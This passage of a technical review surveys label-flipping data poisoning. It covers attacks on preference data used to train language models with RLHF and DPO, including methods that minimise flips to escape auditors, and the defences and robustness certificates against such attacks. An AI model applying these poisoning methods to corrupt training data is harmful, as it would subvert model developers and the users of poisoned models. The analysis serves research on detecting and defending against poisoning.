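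That is less reassuring for language models, which have thousands of features. Kusaka and colleagues tested three such models using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The original RLHFPoison attack flipped 5% of the labels. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on clean labels, and its fourth column gives the number of features per 100 comparisons.

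| Data set | Model | Features | Features per 100 comparisons | Fewer flips | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 1.9 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 2.5 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 3.2 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 4.2 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
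| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 5.5 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 6.9 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |

The reductions follow the order the theory predicts, shrinking as the number of features per comparison grows. There was no reduction on a third data set, whose training part had about 3,056 comparisons, fewer than the number of features in any of the three models. With fewer comparisons than features, the columns of Φ are usually linearly independent, and if they are, no other label change has the same Φζ.

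The claim that the attack with fewer flips preserves the effect is weaker. On HH-RLHF, all three models gave shorter answers than under the original attack, and for Phi-3.5-mini the effect fell by half while the number of flips fell by less than a third. All the models' weights changed during training, so the fixed-feature theorem did not apply to these runs. Kusaka and colleagues report no comparison with the original attack at the same smaller number of flips, so it is unclear whether the linear programme chose better labels or the effect survived with fewer of them.

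The measured reductions in flips make an attack moderately harder for an auditor to detect. If an auditor rechecks 200 randomly chosen labels, an attack that flips 5% of the labels would leave about 10 false ones in the sample, and the most reduced attack in the table would leave about 7. An attack with a tenth of the original flips, as in the calculation with random flips, would leave only one on average, and the auditor would miss the attack more than a third of the time.

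Kusaka and colleagues also warn, based on their lower bound, that anyone who lets an untrusted annotator label k comparisons must be prepared for every reward model whose bound is at most k. But the bound shows only that the annotator cannot produce models outside this set. Some models inside it may be unreachable too, especially since the calculation lets the attacker choose which comparisons to falsify, whereas an annotator can falsify only those they were assigned.

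### Keeping every flip whole

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, which Chenye Yang, Weiyu Xu and Lifeng Lai published in May 2026, requires every flip to be 0 or 1. They study DPO for log-linear policies, in which the log-odds between two answers to the same prompt are a linear function of the weights. The loss is again logistic, with a penalty that keeps the weights near those of a reference model. Whatever the current weights are, flipping a comparison shifts the gradient by the difference between the two answers' features times a temperature β, with a sign that depends on the label.

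Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the weights the attacker wants, and vᵢ the shift from flipping comparison i. Training on the flipped labels ends at those weights exactly when the shifts cancel g:

z₁v₁ + … + zₙvₙ = −g, with every zᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

The attacker looks for the solution with the fewest flips. The equations are the same as those in the linear programme of Kusaka and colleagues, except for the penalty and the scaling by β. Letting zᵢ vary between 0 and 1 turns the problem back into that programme, so the programme's optimum is a lower bound on the number of flips needed. The whole-number problem is NP-hard in general and may have no exact solution.

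Yang, Xu and Lai therefore also allow the shifts to cancel g only approximately. If the remainder has length at most ε, training ends within ε/m of the target weights, where m is the smallest curvature of the loss. The penalty keeps m above zero.

They then prove limits that hold for any method of choosing the flips. If no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, two such vectors differ by at most 2, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. Reaching the target takes at least

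(length of g − ε) / (2β)

flips. If β is 0.1, for example, and g has length 50, an exact attack needs at least 250 flips. An annotator who labelled only 200 comparisons could not produce that model alone, whatever they did with them.

This bound assumes that all the shifts could point the same way. Usually they don't, and Yang, Xu and Lai prove two certificates that take this into account. No attack with K flips can succeed if

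length of g − ε > √K × ‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the most that the matrix of shifts can stretch a vector of length 1, or if

(length of g − ε)² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1)).

Here B is the length of the largest single shift, and μ is the highest similarity between the directions of any two shifts, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. If B is 0.2 and μ is 0.1, then 100 flips can shift the gradient by at most about 6.6, compared with 20 if all the shifts pointed the same way. But because μ depends on the most similar pair in the whole data set, two comparisons with nearly parallel feature differences are enough to bring it close to 1 and the limit back to about 20.

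For exact attacks, the linear programme gives a lower bound at least as strong as any of the three certificates. The inequalities behind the certificates also hold for fractional flips that add up to K, so whenever a certificate rules out K flips, the optimum of the linear programme is also above K. However, the programme has a variable for every comparison, while the certificates need only a few summary numbers. An auditor could also restrict the programme to the comparisons that one annotator labelled. If the restricted programme has no solution, that annotator could not have produced the target model alone.

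Yang, Xu and Lai also offer two search methods. One treats the choice of flips as a problem about lattices, which are grids of points formed by whole-number combinations of vectors. Its penalty, M, must be large enough to discourage "flipping" a label twice but small enough not to favour too few flips. In their artificial test, no value of M satisfies both guarantees, because the first requires M to be at least about 1.69 and the second holds only up to about 0.68. In practice, the method recovered almost all the flips when M was small. The other method repeatedly adds the flip whose direction best matches what remains of the target. In another artificial test, its guarantee covered at most three flips, but it continued to work well beyond that.

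In all these tests, the researchers first chose some flips, calculated the model they would produce and then checked whether each method could recover them, so an exact solution always existed. The artificial data also had at least as many features as comparisons (64 features for 20 comparisons in one test and 200 for 200 in the other). With random vectors like these, the equations have only one solution, even when fractional values are allowed, and ordinary linear algebra would find it. The hard cases have many more comparisons than features, which is also where Kusaka and colleagues found the largest savings.

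On real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set, both methods recovered all seven flips hidden among 50 comparisons. Retraining on the recovered flips gave policies about 0.012 from the target, while the policy after the seven flips was about 0.224 from the clean one. These results confirm that matching the gradient steers this kind of model, but the flips made up 14% of the data.

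The certificates have two further limits as audit tools. They rule out one target model at a time, so an auditor has to decide in advance which models would be harmful. They also rely on shifts that stay constant during training. Yang, Xu and Lai show that for a neural policy the shift depends on the current weights, so the equations apply only near the target. Even an exact solution would then guarantee only that the gradient vanishes at the target weights, and training might still end elsewhere.

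## 2018–2026: defences and guarantees against flipped labels

The simplest defence corrects the labels before training. Others train on the labels as received but limit the harm that false ones can do, and some come with a proof that a certain number of flips could not have changed a prediction.

### Letting the neighbours vote

Along with their greedy attack, Paudice and colleagues proposed relabelling each training example according to the examples around it. For each one, the defender

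1. finds its k nearest neighbours, measured by the distance between their features,
2. works out what share of these neighbours have the more common label, and
3. gives the example that label if the share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise leaves it alone.

The defender can repeat the procedure until no label changes.

The defence relies on the most harmful flips lying far from the boundary, where correctly labelled neighbours will outvote them. If 20% of the labels there are false at random, the chance that at least three of an example's five neighbours have false labels is about 6%, so relabelling reduces the share of false labels to about 6%. With 11 neighbours, it falls to about 1%. Near the boundary, neighbours from the other class cause mistakes, but Paudice and colleagues expect these to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm.

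With two classes and η = 0.5, the majority always reaches the threshold, so the defender replaces every label with its neighbours' majority label. Paudice and colleagues used this setting in their main experiment and chose k using 100 trusted examples. With 20% of the labels flipped, relabelling brought the error back to roughly its clean level on the breast cancer data and Spambase, and to slightly above it on the handwritten digits. Without an attack, relabelling raised the error slightly. Larger values of k helped when there were many flips, and smaller values worked slightly better when there were few.

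The vote fails when the flipped examples lie close together. If k is 5 and the attacker flips six examples that are closer to each other than to anything else, each has five flipped neighbours, so all six keep their false labels after the vote. A correctly labelled example at the edge of the cluster may have three flipped neighbours, and the defender then gives it a false label too. Raising k from 5 to 15 increases the minimum cluster the attacker needs from four flips to nine, but larger neighbourhoods also blur the boundary between the classes.

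Paudice and colleagues did not address clusters of flipped labels that act together, which they left to future work. FALFA's linear programme should favour such clusters, so the defence's success against a greedy attack on 100 examples is weak evidence that it would stop FALFA.

Neighbour checks also depend on the features they use. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested these checks on images, against an attacker who plants a backdoor by changing only labels. The same check worked poorly on features from a network trained on the suspect labels, and much better on features from a public image encoder trained without them. A network that has fitted the false labels tends to place mislabelled images among those of the false class, so their labels match their neighbours' labels. Dey and Islam also retrained the victim model after each clean-up, and found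 that the check that was best at detecting flips did not always leave the safest model. An attacker who knew which check the defender used could evade much of the detection.

The raw columns of a tabular data set aren't derived from the labels either, but the distances between rows depend on how the defender scales each column.

### Training against the worst flips

*Robust Classification* (Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) develops versions of support vector machines, logistic regression and decision trees that are robust to errors in features or labels. For labels, the learner assumes that up to L are false and, without trying to identify them, minimises the loss under the worst possible flips. For a fixed classifier, finding those flips is a linear programme.

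As before, let kᵢ be the loss of example i if its label stays as received, and rᵢ the loss if someone reverses it. The worst flips

maximise (r₁ − k₁)z₁ + … + (rₙ − kₙ)zₙ, with z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ L and every zᵢ between 0 and 1.

A maximisation inside a minimisation is awkward to solve. But every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme that approaches the same optimal value from the other side. Here, set a price q for each flip and a surcharge tᵢ for flipping example i, both zero or positive, such that q + tᵢ ≥ rᵢ − kᵢ for every example. For any permitted flips,

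total increase in loss ≤ (q + t₁)z₁ + … + (q + tₙ)zₙ ≤ Lq + t₁ + … + tₙ.

The second step uses the budget and the fact that no zᵢ exceeds 1, so every feasible choice of dual variables gives an upper limit on the attacker's gain. The limit is exact when q is the L-th largest value of rᵢ − kᵢ, or zero if that value is negative, and the dual variable for each bound zᵢ ≤ 1 is the amount by which rᵢ − kᵢ exceeds q, or zero if it does not. The right-hand side is then the sum of the L largest positive gains, the same total that sorting would give.

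The learner can now replace the inner maximisation with a minimisation over prices. Writing uᵢ for kᵢ + tᵢ, the whole problem is to

minimise (penalty on the classifier) + Lq + u₁ + … + uₙ, with uᵢ ≥ kᵢ, uᵢ + q ≥ rᵢ and q ≥ 0,

over the classifier, q and every uᵢ. For the hinge loss, all these constraints can be written as linear ones, so robust training of an SVM is a single quadratic programme, only modestly larger than the usual one.

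With cross-entropy, rᵢ − kᵢ is the log-odds that the classifier gives the received label. Robust training therefore adds the sum of the L largest log-odds to the loss, which discourages confident predictions. For the logistic regression without features, trained on six positive and three negative examples, ordinary training gives p = 6/9. Robust training gives 5/9 for L = 1 and exactly 1/2 for L = 2, because two flips could have created the positive majority. If an attacker has flipped two of the positive labels, the training set has four positives and five negatives. Robust training with L = 2 again gives 1/2, which avoids a confident mistake but can't recover the right answer.

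The method also guarantees that if at most L labels were flipped, the classifier's loss on the true training labels can't exceed its worst-case loss. Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues report that adding robustness improved accuracy on most of 75 UCI data sets. No attacker had altered these data sets, so the results don't show how well the method withstands optimised flips.

In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Melis Ilayda Bal, Volkan Cevher and Michael Muehlebach object that this kind of training protects an SVM only against flips far from the boundary. Their own defence, FLORAL, flips labels during training. In each round, the defender

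1. ranks the examples by their weights αᵢ in the current SVM,
2. takes the highest-ranked ones and flips a random selection of them, and
3. moves the weights one gradient step towards the best SVM for those labels.

The next round starts again from the received labels. In the experiments, the defender flipped half of the highest-ranked examples each time, or between 1% and 25% of the training set.

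Bal and colleagues argue that the examples that determine the boundary are the most harmful to flip. This is hard to reconcile with the 2012 experiments of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, where flipping the examples nearest the boundary was by far the least efficient strategy on real data. On clean data, FLORAL's training also never flips the examples that ALFA would flip first, because their weight is zero.

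FLORAL's success on poisoned data may instead come from reversing the attacker's flips. If an attacker has already flipped an example deep inside its class, the example grossly violates the SVM's margin and receives the maximum weight. FLORAL is then likely to flip it back in many of the rounds. Bal and colleagues find that FLORAL corrects 25–35% of the false labels it receives.

They tested it on the artificial Moon data, with labels flipped on points far from a linear classifier's boundary. These are the test accuracies at the end of training, in per cent, averaged over five runs. All the SVMs used the same RBF kernel settings, and the corrected kernel is the 2011 defence against noisy labels.

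| Labels flipped | Plain SVM | Corrected kernel | Neighbour relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.8 | 94.0 | 88.1 | 96.6 |
| 5% | 95.7 | 94.0 | 88.1 | 96.6 |
| 10% | 90.0 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| 15% | 82.3 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 91.7 |
| 20% | 77.1 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 86.5 |
| 25% | 71.7 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 76.8 |

FLORAL beat the plain SVM by more than 9 points with 15% or 20% of the labels flipped, and by much less at the other rates. On clean data, neighbour relabelling scored almost 9 points below the plain SVM. At 15% and 20%, its reported scores were identical to the plain SVM's, which suggests that it changed few labels or none. Bal and colleagues adjusted its threshold to the poisoning rate, so other settings might have done better.

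On IMDB film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the flipped labels. A plain SVM on RoBERTa's features reached 85.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from using an SVM.

FLORAL has also been tested more directly against ALFA than the other defences. Bal and colleagues ran it on Moon and MNIST against ALFA, alfa-tilt and Paudice and colleagues' greedy attack, and report that it was more accurate than the alternatives. The corrected kernel had already failed against ALFA in 2012. There seems to be no published test of FLORAL, neighbour relabelling or robust training by duality against FALFA.

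### Certificates from random flips

Testing a defence against one attack shows only whether that attack fails. A robustness certificate is a proof that no set of up to r label flips would change a given prediction. It therefore covers ALFA and FALFA without a test against either, as long as they flip at most r labels.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, published the first certificates of this kind for data poisoning. Conceptually, the defender flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier and records its prediction for one test example, then repeats this many times and adopts the majority prediction. The random flips partly mask the attacker's, because two training sets that differ in r labels produce much the same range of noisy training sets. A clear majority on one must therefore also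 be a majority on the other.

If the majority prediction wins a share p of the votes, the certificate covers every whole number r with

r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) × log((1 − q)/q)].

With p = 0.99, the formula certifies no flips for q = 0.1, four for q = 0.3 and 19 for q = 0.4. More noise certifies more flips for the same majority but also makes a large majority harder to achieve.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training thousands of classifiers by using a linear classifier with a squared loss, for which they can calculate a guaranteed lower limit on p. On Dogfish, a task of telling dogs from fish in photographs, 81.3% of the test examples were classified correctly and certified at a budget that could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. Smoothing reduces accuracy somewhat when there is no attack, from 99.1% to 94.5% on the digits 1 and 7.

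The figure of below 1% assumes that the attacker can choose different flips for each test example. Suppose ten test predictions are all correct, and each depends on a different training label. An attacker can change any one of them with a single flip, so the certified accuracy for one flip is zero. But an attacker who must use the same flip for all ten causes only one error, and the accuracy falls to 90%. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on the accuracy that a single attack would leave on those test examples, and it can be far below that accuracy.

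However, a bound on overall accuracy doesn't guarantee any individual prediction. If a bank knows that at least 90% of its decisions are safe, a loan applicant still can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues recommend certifying individual predictions in such cases. The worst-case loss in robust training by duality is also an overall bound, and it covers only the training examples.

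A defender can also use a certificate when the labels may already be poisoned. If a prediction is certified for 20 flips and the attacker has made at most 20, the certificate covers the true labels too, so training on the true ones would have given the same prediction.

### Finding the exact number by sorting

Smoothing gives only a lower bound on the number of flips a prediction can withstand. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate the exact number for the classifiers described earlier, whose score is a fixed weighted sum of the training labels.

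Suppose five training examples have these labels and weights for one test example.

| Training example | Label | Weight | Contribution to score | Score if only this label is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The contributions add up to a score of 1.6, so the prediction is positive. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, which lowers the score by twice that amount. To make the score negative, the attacker has to flip labels whose contributions total more than 0.8. The largest contribution is only 0.7, so no single flip is enough. Flipping the two largest lowers the score to −1.0. Changing the prediction therefore takes at least two flips, and the exact certificate is one.

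This is again a linear programme with a budget, but retraining does not change its coefficients, so the attacker gains nothing from a second round.

An SVM has such fixed weights if it has no constant b and if

C × (the largest sum of |K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| over all j, for any training example i) ≤ 1,

where C is the cap on the weights αᵢ. Under this condition no margin can exceed 1, so every weight ends at the cap.

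The sum grows with the size of the training set, so C has to shrink. With 10,000 examples and an average similarity of 0.1, the sum is about 1,000, and C can be at most about 0.001. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that a small C may not give the best accuracy on clean data, but describe its performance as competitive.

Kernel regression needs no such restriction. The weights are (K + λI)⁻¹k, where K is the table of similarities between training examples, k lists the test example's similarities to them, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the penalty. But the defender has to work with the full table, which has 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

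Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore also split the training data into separate parts, trained a classifier on each and let the classifiers vote, so that a flipped label affects only one classifier. Older certificates for such ensembles assume that a single flip is enough to change a classifier's vote. If ten classifiers vote nine to one between two classes, with ties going to the original winner, an attacker has to change five votes, so the older certificates guarantee the result against only four flips. If each vote takes at least 20 flips to change, the attacker needs at least 100 flips, so the ensemble is safe against 99.

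For kernel regression, these are the numbers of flips that at least half of the correctly classified test examples could withstand:

| Data set | Few parts | Flips certified | Many parts | Flips certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

Splitting the data into many parts reduced the protection here, although more parts sometimes helped when the regression had a weaker penalty. An SVM with a small C, trained on all of CIFAR-10 without splitting it, still had some predictions certified as correct at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. An earlier ensemble method certified none beyond 500 flips.

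These budgets are small compared with those in the attack experiments. The 219 flips on CIFAR-10 are about 0.4% of the labels, whereas Chang and colleagues compared FALFA and ALFA at 10%. If an attacker flips more labels than a prediction's certified number, the certificate no longer protects that prediction. The prediction isn't necessarily wrong, because the attacker would have to choose the flips to target it.

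The guarantees do not cover the networks that FALFA attacks, either. They are exact for kernel methods and infinitely wide neural networks. For a network of finite width w, the difference from the infinite-width case shrinks roughly in proportion to ln w / √w, so the certificate is only approximate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also computed the image features with encoders trained without labels. If the victim model learned its features from the flipped labels, the weights would depend on those labels, and sorting would no longer give the exact answer.

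### Discarding the most influential comparisons

A similar calculation is possible for preference labels before training. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) base a defence on the constant gradient shift they had earlier used to attack DPO with log-linear policies.

The defender scores each comparison by the size of this shift, which is β times the length of the difference between the two answers' features. A flip reverses the direction of the difference but not its length, so the attacker can't lower a comparison's score by flipping it. Trim-K, the first version of the defence, discards the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips the defender expects, and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the most influential ones less weight, and neither version tries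 to identify the false labels.

Trimming removes the attacker's most efficient targets. In the earlier example, flipping one comparison with a feature difference of 5 could replace flipping ten with a difference of 0.5. If the defender discards that one comparison, the attacker needs ten flips again.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average gradient under Trim-K can be from the gradient on the full clean data. For N comparisons it is at most

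(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K),

where S is the sum of the K highest scores and δ is the highest score among the comparisons that remain. The first part is the cost of discarding data, and the second is the effect of any flips that survive.

This guarantee is never tighter than the limit without any defence, where K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, K is 100, the 100 highest scores are all 0.2, and δ is 0.05. Trimming reduces the largest possible effect of the flips from 0.0020 to about 0.0005, but the guaranteed limit rises from 0.0020 to about 0.0030 because it also allows for the useful information that the defender discards.

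Discarding comparisons may do much less harm than the bound suggests. It does no harm if the discarded comparisons would have pulled the model in the same average direction as the rest. Yang and colleagues account for this in a sharper version of their bound, but a defender would need the clean labels to calculate it. They say that the theory doesn't rank the defences or predict which will do best against a particular attack.

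The experiments used the preference data sets Stanford Human Preferences, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Trim-K helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-scoring comparisons, while Soft-Trim-K offered a smoother trade-off between robustness and keeping the data. Penalising movement away from the reference model could also limit an attack's effect, but it pulled the result away from what clean training would have produced.

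The defender has to choose K without knowing how many labels the attacker flipped. If K is too low, the proof doesn't cover the attack, while a higher K than necessary makes the defender discard useful data. The theory also requires training to stay within a bounded region around the reference model. For non-linear policies, the shift isn't constant, so the defender can't calculate fixed scores in advance. Yang and colleagues have tested only small non-linear policies and call those experiments preliminary.
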